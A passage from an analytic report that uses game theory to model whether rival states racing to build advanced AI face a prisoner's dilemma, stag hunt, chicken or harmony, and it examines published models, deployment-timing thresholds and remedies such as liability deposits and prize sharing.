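The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* goes further, arguing that because everyone shares the risk of extinction while only the winner gets the prize, a rational state treats the risk as fixed and ignores it. That follows only if the risk is the same whether one state races or two do. If a second project adds to the risk, a state that joins the race increases the danger to itself.

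It is hard to tell from a government's conduct which game it is playing. A state may slow down because it lacks chips or money, or because it fears sabotage. If it slows down because it fears its own technology, it may be in a harmony game, or it may be a leader that expects to win anyway while a laggard races. To identify chicken, an observer would also need to know that the state would speed up if its rival stopped. Speeding up is ambiguous too, since a state in chicken may do so to frighten a rival that is still undecided. The state's behaviour is most informative once its rival clearly can no longer turn back.

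An experiment can control what players know, but its payoffs must leave the answer open. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the unsafe move earns more in every round, whatever the other player does. A player receives 2.4 for playing unsafe against safe, 2 when both play unsafe, 1 when both play safe, and 0.6 for playing safe against unsafe. Each round by itself is therefore a deadlock. Playing unsafe also builds up a private risk of losing everything. Once that risk exceeds about 13 per cent, two players who are always unsafe do worse than two who are always safe. But because the risk is private, a player who joins an unsafe rival does not add to the rival's risk. Players who speed up when they fall behind therefore show how people respond to being behind, but not whether they would yield if a second racer made a shared disaster more likely.

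## Whose systems endanger whom

The four views differ mainly over how the danger changes when a second state joins the race. Under added risk, every project can go wrong by itself, so a second racer's system raises the total danger, and a state that stays out makes the world safer, itself included. Under replaced risk, only one system will ever matter, so a second racer's system only replaces the rival's as the source of danger, and a state that stays out leaves its rival to build that system. Writers who call the danger "shared" often do not say which of these they mean.

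### Added risk

A small model shows why this matters. The model and all the calculations based on it in this section are original to this report. It uses four quantities:

- g, what a state gains by racing alone;
- l, what a state loses by being left behind;
- a, the expected harm that a state suffers from its own system;
- b, the expected harm that it suffers from its rival's system.

If both states pause, each gets 0. A lone racer gets g − a, and a lone pauser gets −l − b. If both race, neither gets ahead, and each is left with the danger from two systems, −a − b. The two comparisons that decide a state's best replies are then

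T − R = g − a

P − S = (−a − b) − (−l − b) = l − a

A state races against a paused rival if a is below g, and against a racing rival if a is below l. Neither comparison includes b, the harm from the rival's system, because a state suffers that harm whenever its rival races, whether or not it races itself.

All four of the main games follow from the position of a relative to g and l. In these examples b is 3.

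| Outcome for one state | g = 4, l = 6, a = 2 | g = 4, l = 6, a = 5 | g = 6, l = 4, a = 5 | g = 4, l = 6, a = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T: it races, the rival pauses | 2 | −1 | 1 | −4 |
| R: both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P: both race | −5 | −8 | −8 | −11 |
| S: it pauses, the rival races | −9 | −9 | −7 | −9 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken | Harmony |

If a is below both g and l, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and if a is above both, it is harmony. If a is between them, the game is a stag hunt when the state fears defeat more than it wants victory (l above g), and chicken when it wants victory more than it fears defeat (g above l). Deadlock cannot arise here, because neither state gains anything when both race. It would arise if each then gained more than a + b from the technology.

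The example of chicken in the previous section fits the same pattern, with g at 8 and a at 7. The 6 that each state gained when both raced corresponds to l, because a state gave it up by not joining the race.

### What fear of the rival's system does

Suppose that in the first column b rises from 3 to 30, perhaps because a government learns that its rival's laboratories are reckless. The government's payoff from mutual racing falls from −5 to −32, so it would give up a great deal for a mutual pause. But it still gains 2 by racing against a paused rival, and it still does 4 better by racing than by pausing if the rival races. The greater danger therefore makes it want a treaty more but doesn't reduce its incentive to break one.

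A more frightening rival doesn't change how much assurance a state needs in a stag hunt either. The critical belief is (l − a) / (l − g), which doesn't depend on b and equals one half in the second column. If a rose from 5 to 5.5, the critical belief would fall to one quarter.

A government can therefore respond quite differently to two similar warnings. A report that a foreign laboratory nearly lost control of a system raises b, but it raises a only if the government thinks its own laboratories could fail in the same way, which is more likely if both countries use similar methods. Officials who blame the incident on foreign incompetence would support an agreement but keep racing.

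A single simultaneous choice leaves out some ways that b can matter. A paused state that sabotages its rival's project saves itself l + b, so it has more reason to sabotage a more dangerous rival. In a repeated game, a higher b also makes the threat of a renewed race worse.

The harm a includes only what a state itself suffers. Abraham and colleagues suggest, as a possible extension of their RAND model, that one country may be better than another at shifting the risks of unaligned AGI onto others. If a government in the second column could cut its own expected harm from 5 to 2 by shifting most of the damage abroad, its payoffs would become those of a prisoner's dilemma. Its rival's payoffs would still be those of a stag hunt, but it would also race once it understood this.

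### Replaced risk

Now suppose that the first finished system settles everything. Either its makers control it and stop all others, or they lose control and nobody gets a second chance. Both states' systems carry the same expected harm, h. The payoffs become

T = g − h

R = 0

P = −h

S = −l − h

A state that joins a racing rival now gains l and adds no danger, so it always joins. Whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt then depends only on how h compares with g. If h takes the values that a had in the table, the first two columns keep their games, the third changes from chicken to a prisoner's dilemma, and the fourth from harmony to a stag hunt. Under added risk, a danger of 8 was enough to keep a state out of the race, but now it does so only if the state trusts its rival to stay out too.

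The two states' systems may not be equally dangerous. If each racer has an even chance of finishing first, mutual racing brings an expected harm of (a + b) / 2, and joining a racing rival is worth

P − S = l + (b − a) / 2

Here b does affect the best reply, and a higher b favours racing. With l = 6 and a = 8, joining is worth 3.5 if b is 3 and 12 if b is 20, because a state that wins prevents its rival's system from being built, and that system is more dangerous when b is higher. Pausing alone is the better reply only if a exceeds b by more than 2l, so a state must think its own system far more dangerous than its rival's.

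Many real cases would fall between the two assumptions. Let k be the share of a state's own danger that adds to the danger from a racing rival, so that k is 1 for added risk and 0 for replaced risk between equals. A state then pauses alone if ka is greater than l. With the values in the fourth column of the table, k must be above 0.75.

### When either of two systems can cause doom

The earlier threshold model, in which winning was worth W, losing L and doom −D, assumed replaced risk, because only the winner's system could cause doom. Suppose instead that two racers both finish their systems, and that each system independently has a probability p of causing doom. The payoffs for T, R and S stay the same, but both systems now have to work:

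P = (1 − p)² × (W + L)/2 − (1 − (1 − p)²) × D

A state then prefers to pause even if its rival races when

p > (W − L) / (2D + W + L)

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is one ninth (about 11 per cent) when L = −W and 25 per cent when L = −3W.

| Value of losing (D = 9W) | Prisoner's dilemma | Intermediate range | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = −0.5W | p from 1.4% to 8.1% | Chicken, 8.1% to 10% | Above 10% |
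| L = −W | Below 10% | Stag hunt, 10% to 11% | Above 11% |
| L = −3W | Below 10% | Stag hunt, 10% to 25% | Above 25% |
| L = −9W | Below 10% | Stag hunt, above 10% | Never |

In the first row, the game is deadlock if p is below 1.4 per cent. The game is chicken only when losing is a fairly mild setback, and then only in a narrow range. In the last row, losing is as bad as doom, and a state that expects its rival to race always races too.

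Counting the second system matters even when it doesn't change the type of game. At p = 20 per cent and L = −3W, both versions of the model give a stag hunt. But the critical belief falls from 62 per cent when only the winner's system counts to 24 per cent when both do, because racing against a rival who races is then only slightly better than staying out.

Independence is a strong assumption, because two laboratories that train their systems in much the same way may make the same mistake, and then both systems fail or neither does. The threshold for pausing alone applies to the chance that a state's own system causes doom when its rival's does not. Suppose each system has a 20 per cent chance of failing, but they share most of their flaws, so that one fails only 2 per cent of the time when the other has held. With L = −W, the states are back in a stag hunt, since 2 per cent is far below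 the 11 per cent threshold. Similar technology therefore makes a rival's accident a better warning about one's own system, but it also weakens the reason for staying out of a race that the rival has already joined.

### Why the RAND model has only two games

The model by Abraham and colleagues produces neither chicken nor harmony, because joining a racing rival improves a state's odds without adding any danger. The shared cost c is the same whether one state races or both do.

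The paper's appendix says chicken could arise if the slower state is more likely to come first and either second place has a better payoff or c is negative. But by the paper's formulas, chicken requires a negative c, which would mean that reckless development benefits everyone. Harmony could arise under a less strange condition, if coming second were better than coming first, for instance because the second state could adopt a tested technology cheaply.

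Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two racers might make catastrophe more likely than one would, and that this would change the game. The earlier example of their model, in which a head start is worth 1.6, can easily be changed so that a second racer further lowers both states' payoffs.

| | A second racer adds 1 | A second racer adds 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The first racer costs each state 1 | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
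| The first racer costs each state 2 | Stag hunt | Harmony |

With one extra number, the model can produce all four games. Chicken requires the second racer to add more danger than the first. This could happen because c in this model includes the risk of war between great powers as well as the loss of control, and a close race between two states could make war more likely than a lone project would.

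### Why a model with harmony still has no chicken

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a state that joins a racing rival adds some danger, because it might have won safely if it had paused. The game can therefore be Harmony if the harm from losing control, C, is great enough.

The game is chicken only if a state would yield to a racing rival at a lower C than it would take to stop that state from racing against a paused rival. Racing multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), where σ measures how much luck affects the result. The thresholds in the paper's appendix imply that the game is chicken only if this factor is below 1 / 0.85, or about 1.18. The paper uses σ values of 0.1 and 0.2, which give factors of about 4.5 and 2.1, both too high for chicken.

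A larger σ would not be enough. If the factor were below 1.18, a state would race against a paused rival only if C were below Wq − 1, where W is the winner's advantage and q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same move. A state's payoff is 1 − Wq from a mutual pause and −C from a catastrophe, so it would race only if it preferred a catastrophe to a mutual pause. No government for which losing control has a payoff of zero or less (C ≥ 0) can be playing chicken in this model.

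These thresholds depend heavily on the assumption that the race ends with the first success. Suppose instead that every racing state eventually finishes its system and that each system has an independent 15 per cent chance of escaping control, with the odds of coming first unchanged. For equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the lowest C at which a state pauses if its rival pauses falls from 1.6 to 1.3. The lowest C at which it pauses even if its rival races falls from 8.9 to 1.6. Harmony then begins at a C only slightly above the point where the prisoner's dilemma ends, and no longer seems to require an extreme fear of losing control.

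### A leader whose danger is its own

The order in which states reach a dangerous level of capability can also matter. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any moment, and suggests that the results might apply to competition between the United States and China. Safety advances at a fixed speed v, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. The chance of disaster at any moment depends on how far the more capable firm has moved beyond what is safe. The follower adds nothing to that chance, so this too is a form of replaced risk.

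A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's, and a disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger in an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make endless racing exactly as unattractive as it is under the true, changing rate. They find three regions:

- below (1 − v)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing (advancing only as fast as safety does) is not;
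- from there up to (1 − v)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria;
- above (1 − v)α, pacing is an equilibrium and endless racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and v = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The first region is a deadlock because both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, though the rest of the world might want them to slow down. The second region is a stag hunt. Its width is (1 − v)β, so it exists only because each firm loses when the other advances.

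The third region resembles harmony, which a simple model of replaced risk between equals does not produce. A leader is the only source of danger until its rival catches up, so slowing down makes it safer for a time even if the rival never slows. In one example, with an effective hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead gets 0.3396 by slowing down until its rival draws level and then racing again, but 0.3448 by racing throughout, so it does not slow down. Above the upper boundary, a short period at the safe level is worth more to the firm than the lead it gives up. A firm that slows down for this reason may still start racing again, so its restraint is weaker than that of a state in true harmony.

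The firms in this model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Pacing would be easier to sustain in the model if they also counted any of society's losses.

### What the published models assume

The table compares the models by their treatment of a second racer.

| Model | Danger when a second state joins | Games it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Unchanged, since one fixed cost applies if anyone races | Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt |
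| The threshold model with W, L, D and p | Unchanged, since only the winner's system counts | Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt, deadlock if losing is mild |
| Grace's example of two armed players | Unchanged, since any building carries the same danger | Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt, harmony |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | Somewhat higher, since a paused state might have won safely | Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt, harmony, a cautious leader with a racing laggard |
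| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Unchanged, since the first system deployed decides | A race to deploy first |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Unchanged while the second firm is behind | Deadlock, stag hunt, a game close to harmony |
| *A Theory of International AI Coordination* | Higher, since each project adds its own danger | Chicken, or a stag hunt if cheating ends the joint programme |
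| Katzke and Futerman | Not modelled separately, since they choose the payoffs directly | Stag hunt |
| Root | Builds up over time in the last version | Mutual sabotage at first, then conditions for cooperation |

Grace's example reaches harmony without added risk only because building has a cost of its own. In most of the other models, how the second racer is treated largely determines which games are possible, regardless of the level of danger assumed. Most of the models would not have produced chicken whatever governments wanted, so its rarity in this literature is weak evidence that governments are not playing it.

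### The belief that one's own system is safer

Under replaced risk, a state that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's has a further reason to race. The finance scholar David Tan formalizes this reason in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In his model, the first state to deploy AGI pays a cost I, and wins a prize V if its system is safe. If the system is unsafe, both states suffer a loss D. When both systems are equally likely to be safe, the size of D does not affect how much a state wants to be first.

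Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that refrains from striking can expect its own deterrent to protect it, so a bigger catastrophe makes a first strike less attractive. In his AGI race, a state that waits has no such protection.

Now let π_self be the probability that a state's own system is safe, as that state sees it, and π_rival the probability that its rival's is. If the loser gets none of the prize, the advantage of being first instead of second is

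π_self × V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. It is the harm a state expects to prevent by developing advanced AI before a less careful rival does, and it grows with D. The more a state worries about disaster, the more it wants to be first, if it considers itself the safer developer.

Suppose that V is 20, I is 2, and a state thinks its own system is 90 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's is 80 per cent likely to be safe. Tan's formulas then give the following payoffs, with 0 if nobody deploys.

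| Outcome for one state | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| It deploys first | 6 | −84 |
| Its rival deploys first | −20 | −200 |
| Nobody deploys | 0 | 0 |
| Saviour premium | 10 | 100 |

With the larger D, being first is terrible but still 116 better than being second, and a mutual pause would be better than either. The most worried state therefore has the most to gain from an agreement and the strongest motive to race if it cannot get one.

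The premium compares coming first with coming second, so it matters only if the rival would otherwise go ahead. In the terms used earlier, it raises P relative to S and leaves T and R unchanged. It cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because a state's confidence in its own system does not by itself give it a reason to deploy when its rival has stopped. But it does make mutual pausing harder to achieve, because a state must be surer that its rival will pause before pausing itself. Under replaced risk with g = 4, l = 6 and a = 5, the state needs to be 86 per cent sure if the rival's system is as dangerous as its own, and 92 per cent sure if it thinks the rival's is three times as dangerous.

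Each of two rivals can hold this belief about the other, although they cannot both be right. If both systems are 80 per cent safe, but each state rates its own at 85 and its rival's at 75, each sees a premium of 10 when D is 100, while the true premium is zero. Rushing also makes each state's own system less safe. In Tan's model, the probability of a safe system rises with research time. If that probability would be 86 per cent after four years, it is only 63 per cent after two. A state that halves its four-year schedule to overtake a rival therefore loses 23 points of safety, more than twice the 10-point advantage it believed it was protecting.

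Tan finds this reasoning among the heads of laboratories. He cites Dario Amodei's argument that Anthropic must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Elon Musk's presentation of xAI as a corrective to competitors such as OpenAI and Google. His third example fits less well, because Sam Altman's description of American-led, democratic AGI as a hedge against authoritarian alternatives concerns who would hold power if the technology worked. That is a fear of being left behind, so it belongs in l. A government could feel it strongly even if it thought both countries' engineers were equally competent.

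The premium can also be negative, a case Tan does not pursue. This happens when a state thinks its rival is the safer developer, and a larger D then makes it more willing to come second. Few governments are likely to admit this, but they could shrink the premium by sharing safety methods or letting outsiders check their systems. In the example above, if a state's help raised its rival's chance of a safe system from 80 to 90 per cent, the premium would vanish and the more careful state would lose this reason to hurry.

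Building advanced AI first protects the world from a reckless rival only if the winner can then stop the rival's project or make its system harmless, so that the winner's risk replaces the rival's. If the rival would finish anyway, the hurried project just adds another source of danger.

### Which assumption is more realistic

No experiment or historical record settles the question, and works that rely on either assumption offer little evidence for it. The answer probably depends on the kind of danger. Each project seems to add to the risk of misuse, since it creates another set of models for criminals to steal or buy. War over AI would usually require at least two contenders. Abraham and colleagues use a fixed cost that a single racer can incur in full, which doesn't fit either danger very well.

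Whether a rival's system adds to the risk of losing control depends mainly on how much power the first successful developer would have. A winner with a decisive and lasting advantage could prevent anyone else from finishing, so the risk from its system would replace the risk from the rival's. If the advantage were smaller, or took years to build up, the rival's system would arrive too and add to the risk. The size of the advantage also affects how much winning is worth. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a decisive lead implies large values for g and l, and also rules out much of the added risk that might have made a state hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about such a lead imply smaller values and more added risk, both of which favour restraint. The disputes over how much winning is worth and over whose systems matter are therefore harder to separate than they appear in the models.

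The timing of the danger could produce added risk even if the winner takes everything. The models of replaced risk place all the danger at the moment someone completes or deploys the decisive system. But a state might lose control of an earlier system that was strong enough to do great damage but too weak to decide the contest. Two projects would then both pose that danger for as long as the race lasted. Root's model comes closest to this in the version where risks accumulate, which is the version in which conditions for cooperation appear.

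Governments may also disagree about whether the risk is added or replaced. Suppose A believes it is added and B believes it is replaced, and both put the harm from a system at 8, with g = 4 and l = 6. A's payoffs make a harmony game, so A pauses whatever B does. B's payoffs make a stag hunt, so B pauses too once it knows that A will. If the harm is 5 instead, with g = 6 and l = 4, A is playing chicken and B is in a prisoner's dilemma, so B races and A pauses.

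## When to deploy, if the first to deploy takes the risk

In most of the models so far, each state chooses once between racing and pausing. A government whose dangerous system is almost ready instead has to choose when to deploy it. It can deploy now, or test the system for another month and then decide again. Testing makes the system safer, but the rival may deploy first, so two governments that both want a safe system may still deploy far too early.

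### Preemption games and waiting games

Economists call such a contest a game of timing. Its outcome depends mainly on whether it is better to move first or second.

In a preemption game, moving first brings an advantage, so each player moves earlier than it would alone. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) analyses two firms that each decide when to adopt a new technology. If one firm plans to adopt on a date when being first is better than being second, the other gains by adopting just before it. Each firm therefore has reason to move before the other, and the planned dates get earlier until being first is no better than being second. If preemption brings only a small gain, however, both firms can adopt late, which is best for both.

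In a waiting game, also called a war of attrition, each player does better by moving second, so each waits for the other. Maynard Smith introduced it in 1974 to study conflicts between animals, and economists later applied it to price wars and bargaining. *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988) defines it by two main conditions: a player always does better if the other moves first, but a player that has to move first prefers to do so sooner. *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2022) applies it to firms entering a new market, where later entrants benefit from what the first one does. Each firm hopes to follow, so the firms enter too late.

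Uncertainty can turn a preemption game into a waiting game. According to *A Reverse War of Attrition* (2026), Hoppe showed in 2000 that this happens when a new technology becomes less likely to be profitable, because a firm that waits can learn from its rival's attempt.

If the failure of an untested AI system would harm everyone, a state can't avoid the risk by letting its rival deploy first. This weakens the case for treating deployment as a waiting game, in which each state waits for the other to take the risk.

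### Tan's two thresholds

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper David Tan wrote in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, models the AI race using real options theory, a branch of finance that puts a value on the freedom to postpone an investment. Under this theory, waiting is normally better when an investment is irreversible and its value is uncertain. Tan asks why the United States and China are speeding up instead.

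In his model, the value of the prize, V, moves up and down at random over time. The first state to deploy pays a sunk cost I, and its system is safe with probability π. If the system is safe, the second state gets a share s of the prize and the first keeps the rest. If it is unsafe, each state loses D. The expected payoffs are

first to deploy: (1 − s)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: sπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines. When a state compares being first with being second, that loss therefore cancels out, and being first is better if V exceeds the preemption threshold:

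V_P = I / ((1 − 2s)π)

Tan compares this with a survival threshold, the value of V at which the first state breaks even after counting its own loss from a catastrophe:

V_S = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − s)π)

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region. In this region, a state expects to lose by deploying, but it deploys anyway because it expects to lose more if its rival deploys first. The revised paper adds a social threshold, at which the two states' combined payoff reaches zero. This threshold is higher than the survival threshold because the combined payoff includes the catastrophe twice, once for each state.

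Suppose that I is 1, the second state gets nothing, and a system has a 50 per cent chance of being safe. (The numerical examples in this section, and the variations on Tan's model, are original to this report.)

| Value of V needed | D = 10 | D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption threshold | 2 | 2 |
| Survival threshold | 12 | 102 |
| Social threshold | 22 | 202 |

Making the catastrophe ten times as bad raises the second and third thresholds but not the first, so the suicide region grows. Tan concludes that a greater danger does not deter the race. He places the current contest between the United States and China inside the region, but only as an illustration, since he says D and π cannot be observed in practice.

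### How early they deploy

In Tan's model, the chance that a system is safe after t years of research is π = 1 − e^(−λt), which rises more and more slowly. To show what preemption does, this example uses λ = 0.5, as in the earlier example of a state that halved its schedule, and keeps V at 5, I at 1 and D at 10.

| Research time before deployment | Chance that the system is safe | Payoff from being first | Payoff from being second |
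|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 20% | −8.0 | −8.0 |
| 1 year | 39% | −5.1 | −6.1 |
| 2 years | 63% | −1.5 | −3.7 |
| 4 years | 86% | 2.0 | −1.4 |
| 8 years | 98% | 3.7 | −0.2 |

Suppose B plans to deploy after eight years. A can wait and get −0.2, or deploy just before B and get almost 3.7, so A moves first. B can foresee this, so it moves earlier. As with Fudenberg and Tirole's firms, the date keeps getting earlier until deploying first is no better than deploying second, which happens at about five months. The system then has a one in five chance of being safe, and each state expects −8. Either would have been better off coming second in year four. If D were 100, they would still deploy after five months, and each would expect −80.

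The exception for small gains also applies here. A state would have little reason to hurry if it could quickly copy the first state's system and share in the benefits. Tan rules this out by assuming that the winner takes nearly everything, an assumption that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute. In the example with thresholds at 2 and 12, the preemption threshold would rise from 2 to 4 if the second state received a quarter of the prize, and to 10 if it received 40 per cent.

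### When the danger stops cancelling out

The cancellation depends on what a state expects if it waits. Tan compares being first with being second, so he assumes that if one state holds back, the other deploys an equally risky system at the same moment. Suppose instead that if a state waits, there is a probability q that nobody deploys, in which case it gets 0. Waiting is then worth −(1 − q)(1 − π)D, and the state deploys only if V exceeds

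(I + q(1 − π)D) / π

| Chance that nobody deploys | Threshold if D = 10 | Threshold if D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 3 | 12 |
| 50% | 7 | 52 |
| 100% | 12 | 102 |

Unless q is zero, a greater catastrophe makes a state more cautious. If V is 5 and D is 10, the state waits when it puts q above 30 per cent. If D rises to 100, it waits when it puts q above only 3 per cent. When q is 1, the threshold equals both the survival threshold and the one Tan calculates for a nuclear first strike.

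The suicide region is therefore a stag hunt, in which each state would rather nobody deployed, but would rather deploy than let its rival deploy. The other games appear outside this region. The table assumes that the states choose once between deploying now and never deploying, and that each has an even chance of being first if both deploy.

| Value of the prize | Game if D = 10 | Game if D = 100 |
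|---|---|---|
| V = 1 | Harmony | Harmony |
| V = 5 | Stag hunt | Stag hunt |
| V = 15 | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
| V = 50 | Deadlock | Stag hunt |
| V = 150 | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma |

This reading of the region's widening is more hopeful than Tan's. If the prize is 50 and each state fears a loss of 10, both would deploy regardless of what they believed about each other. If each fears a loss of 100 instead, it would wait if it trusted the other to wait. The greater fear makes a mutual pause possible, but the states would still need to trust each other.

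A state may be willing to wait if it believes that its rival will only delay deployment, because the rival's system will be safer by then. In the example with V at 5, a state that deploys after one year expects a payoff of −5.1. If it could count on its rival to hold off for about four months longer, it would do better to wait, even if it then came second. With D at 100, an assured delay of twelve days would be enough. Tan says that reliable monitoring could calm the race in its early stages by showing each state that its rival cannot deploy for a long time. But he expects that near the end, a lagging state will see that its rival is nearly ready and rush out an unsafe system.

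In one respect, the formulas understate the incentive to deploy first, because they omit any harm from losing to a rival whose system is safe. If the winner keeps the whole prize, the loser gets 0, the same as if nobody had deployed. Yet the Lowy Institute article, which presents the same argument for general readers, describes defeat as fatal. Suppose the loser gets −4 instead. With V at 5 and D at 10, a state would then need a 50 per cent chance that its rival will hold back before it would wait, up from 30 per cent. The preemption threshold would fall below zero, so a state that was sure its rival would deploy would want to go first even if the prize were worth nothing.

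### When failure hurts the deployer more

A state has another reason to wait if a failure does most of its damage at home. Let the second state suffer only a fraction f of the deployer's loss. If the second state gets none of the prize, it is better to be first only if V exceeds

(I + (1 − f)(1 − π)D) / π

When D is 10 and f is one half, this threshold is 7. If V is between 2 and 7, coming second is now better than coming first, though neither is as good as nobody deploying. The game is harmony, so each state holds back without being asked.

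This is a true waiting game only if each state wants somebody to deploy. Suppose V is 20, the second state gets 30 per cent of the prize by copying a system that has been shown to work, and it suffers only a fifth of the damage if the system fails. The first state then gets 1 and the second gets 2, while both get 0 if nobody deploys. As in chicken, each state's best reply is the opposite of what its rival does, but here each wants the other to go first, whereas in chicken each wants to be the one that races.

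Suppose also that all these payoffs shrink by 20 per cent a year while both states wait. In the equilibrium where the two behave alike, each deploys at a random time, at a rate of 20 per cent a year. At that rate, what a state loses by waiting equals what it can expect to gain from its rival deploying first. The first deployment comes after two and a half years on average, and each state expects a payoff of 1, no more than it would get by deploying at once. Hendricks and his co-authors show that such games also have equilibria in which one player gives in immediately.

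The standard theory of waiting games applies only if the payoff from going first falls over time. A new AI system would not meet this condition initially, because research would be making it safer quickly. During that period, both states would have reason to wait even without a contest over who goes first. The contest would begin once another year of research was worth less than another year of use.

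How well this fits AI depends on the kind of accident. If a hospital's AI system fails, it harms patients in the country that installed it, and other countries can learn from the failure. A loss of control large enough to harm whole states would probably spread to other countries, so f would be close to 1 and Tan's assumption would be nearly right.

### A race in which waiting brings knowledge

In the dynamic model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, states have a positive reason to wait. The only public version of the paper appears to be a November 2022 draft, which Stafford, Trager and Dafoe mark as preliminary.

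Each state has one of three levels of knowledge about a technology. In each period, it may move up a level by chance, and it sees its own level and its rival's. It then chooses whether to deploy the technology and, if so, which version. The most powerful version it can build is the most likely to win the race and the most likely to cause a disaster. A less powerful version is safer because the state understands it better. At the third level, a state can deploy with no risk. A disaster gives both states a payoff of −1. Otherwise, the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e measures the enmity between them. Because e is below 1, a disaster is always worse than defeat.

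Take two states tied at the middle level. If both wait for the safe version, each has an even chance of winning and expects −e/2. Let x be the chance that one attempt with the less powerful version ends the race, by victory or disaster, and δ the chance that it causes a disaster. Trying once raises a state's expected payoff by xe/2 and lowers it by δ, so both can keep waiting if

xe ≤ 2δ

This is the paper's condition for a race without any risk, provided that the more powerful version is dangerous enough that neither state is tempted to use it. If x is one half and enmity, e, is 0.3, both states wait only if an attempt has at least a 7.5 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity doubles to 0.6, the minimum rises to 15 per cent. The size of the danger affects the decision here because a state that waits can hope to win later with a safe system.

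In the paper's main example of safety work backfiring, one state starts ahead and e is 0.3. If the most powerful version has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster, both states deploy it at every stage. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard holds back until it catches up. Above 20 per cent, the leader waits too, and if the laggard catches up, both deploy only the less powerful version. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore lead both states to deploy a version they would otherwise not have deployed. These results are for the safest of the possible equilibria, so real states might do worse.

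The authors note that other countries could reduce the danger from a capable and hostile laggard by helping it catch up or by helping the leader pull further ahead. They warn against relying on either approach and suggest that reducing the hostility itself may be better.

The model's results are largely similar without the perfectly safe third level. If a disaster harms only the state that deploys, a state no longer has any reason to hurry to prevent its rival's accident, but the competition to win can still make both reckless. The paper's example of such private harm is the rapid move from biplanes to jets in the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people.

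In both this model and Tan's, the risk arises at deployment. AI companies often use more capable systems internally than they offer to the public. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* allows for this by assuming that a firm's internal advances bring profit and risk only after a lag. If a system could escape while its makers were still testing it, a state that delayed deployment would be less safe than any of these models imply.

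### Liability and prize sharing

Tan thinks that voluntary agreements to pause are unlikely to work, because they leave the payoffs unchanged. He proposes two ways to change them.

The first is a private liability, a penalty that only the deploying state or company bears. Because it appears in only one of the two payoffs, it does not cancel out. Tan calculates that if the winner takes everything, a penalty of 2D for an unsafe deployment raises the preemption threshold to the social threshold, from 2 to 22 when D is 10.

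Nobody could collect such a penalty after an extinction, so Tan wants developers to hand over the money in advance, to an independent custodian or through a catastrophe bond. They would lose it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. In his formula, however, developers pay the penalty only if the system turns out to be unsafe. If they lost the deposit whenever they deployed without a certificate, a deposit of 10 would have the same effect as a penalty of 20 in this example.

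Tan concedes that no company or government could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe. He thinks the method suits disasters that people would survive, and that smaller deposits would still help. He also grants that a state might gladly forfeit its deposit for total dominance. Rival states would also need to find a custodian that both trusted and neither could overrule.

Even with a full penalty, both states would still expect to lose from deployment at some prizes. At a prize of 22, the first state to deploy would expect −5, the same as the second state, and it would break even only at 32. The penalty raises both the prize at which a state would deploy and the prize at which it would break even by 20, so the range in which it deploys at an expected loss is as wide as before. Deployment within that range now benefits the two states and the recipient of the penalty combined, but each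 state would still prefer that nobody deployed.

Prize sharing, Tan's second remedy, does not have this defect. He draws on the windfall clause, a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues (2020) to redistribute the gains from AGI after it arrives. The share that the second state must receive is

s* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

The share s* is about 45 per cent if D is 10 and 49.5 per cent if D is 100. At that share, all three thresholds are equal (22 if D is 10), and a state deploys first only when it expects to gain by doing so. Since nobody knows D or π, Tan recommends a share above s*. He argues that delaying too long causes finite losses, while deploying too soon may cause infinite ones.

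The problem with this remedy is that the winner would share only after it had won. Tan needs the remedy because he expects the winner to dominate every field, but such a state could refuse to share, and its rival would know this beforehand. A promise to share is most credible when the winner's advantage is limited, which is also when states have the least reason to preempt. The pact in *The IAEA Solution* partly avoids the problem because the leader gives the laggard technical knowledge in return for restraint, while the laggard can still respond to a breach. But when the rewards of supremacy are high, that pact prevents a race only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large.

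### Would a smaller disaster change their minds?

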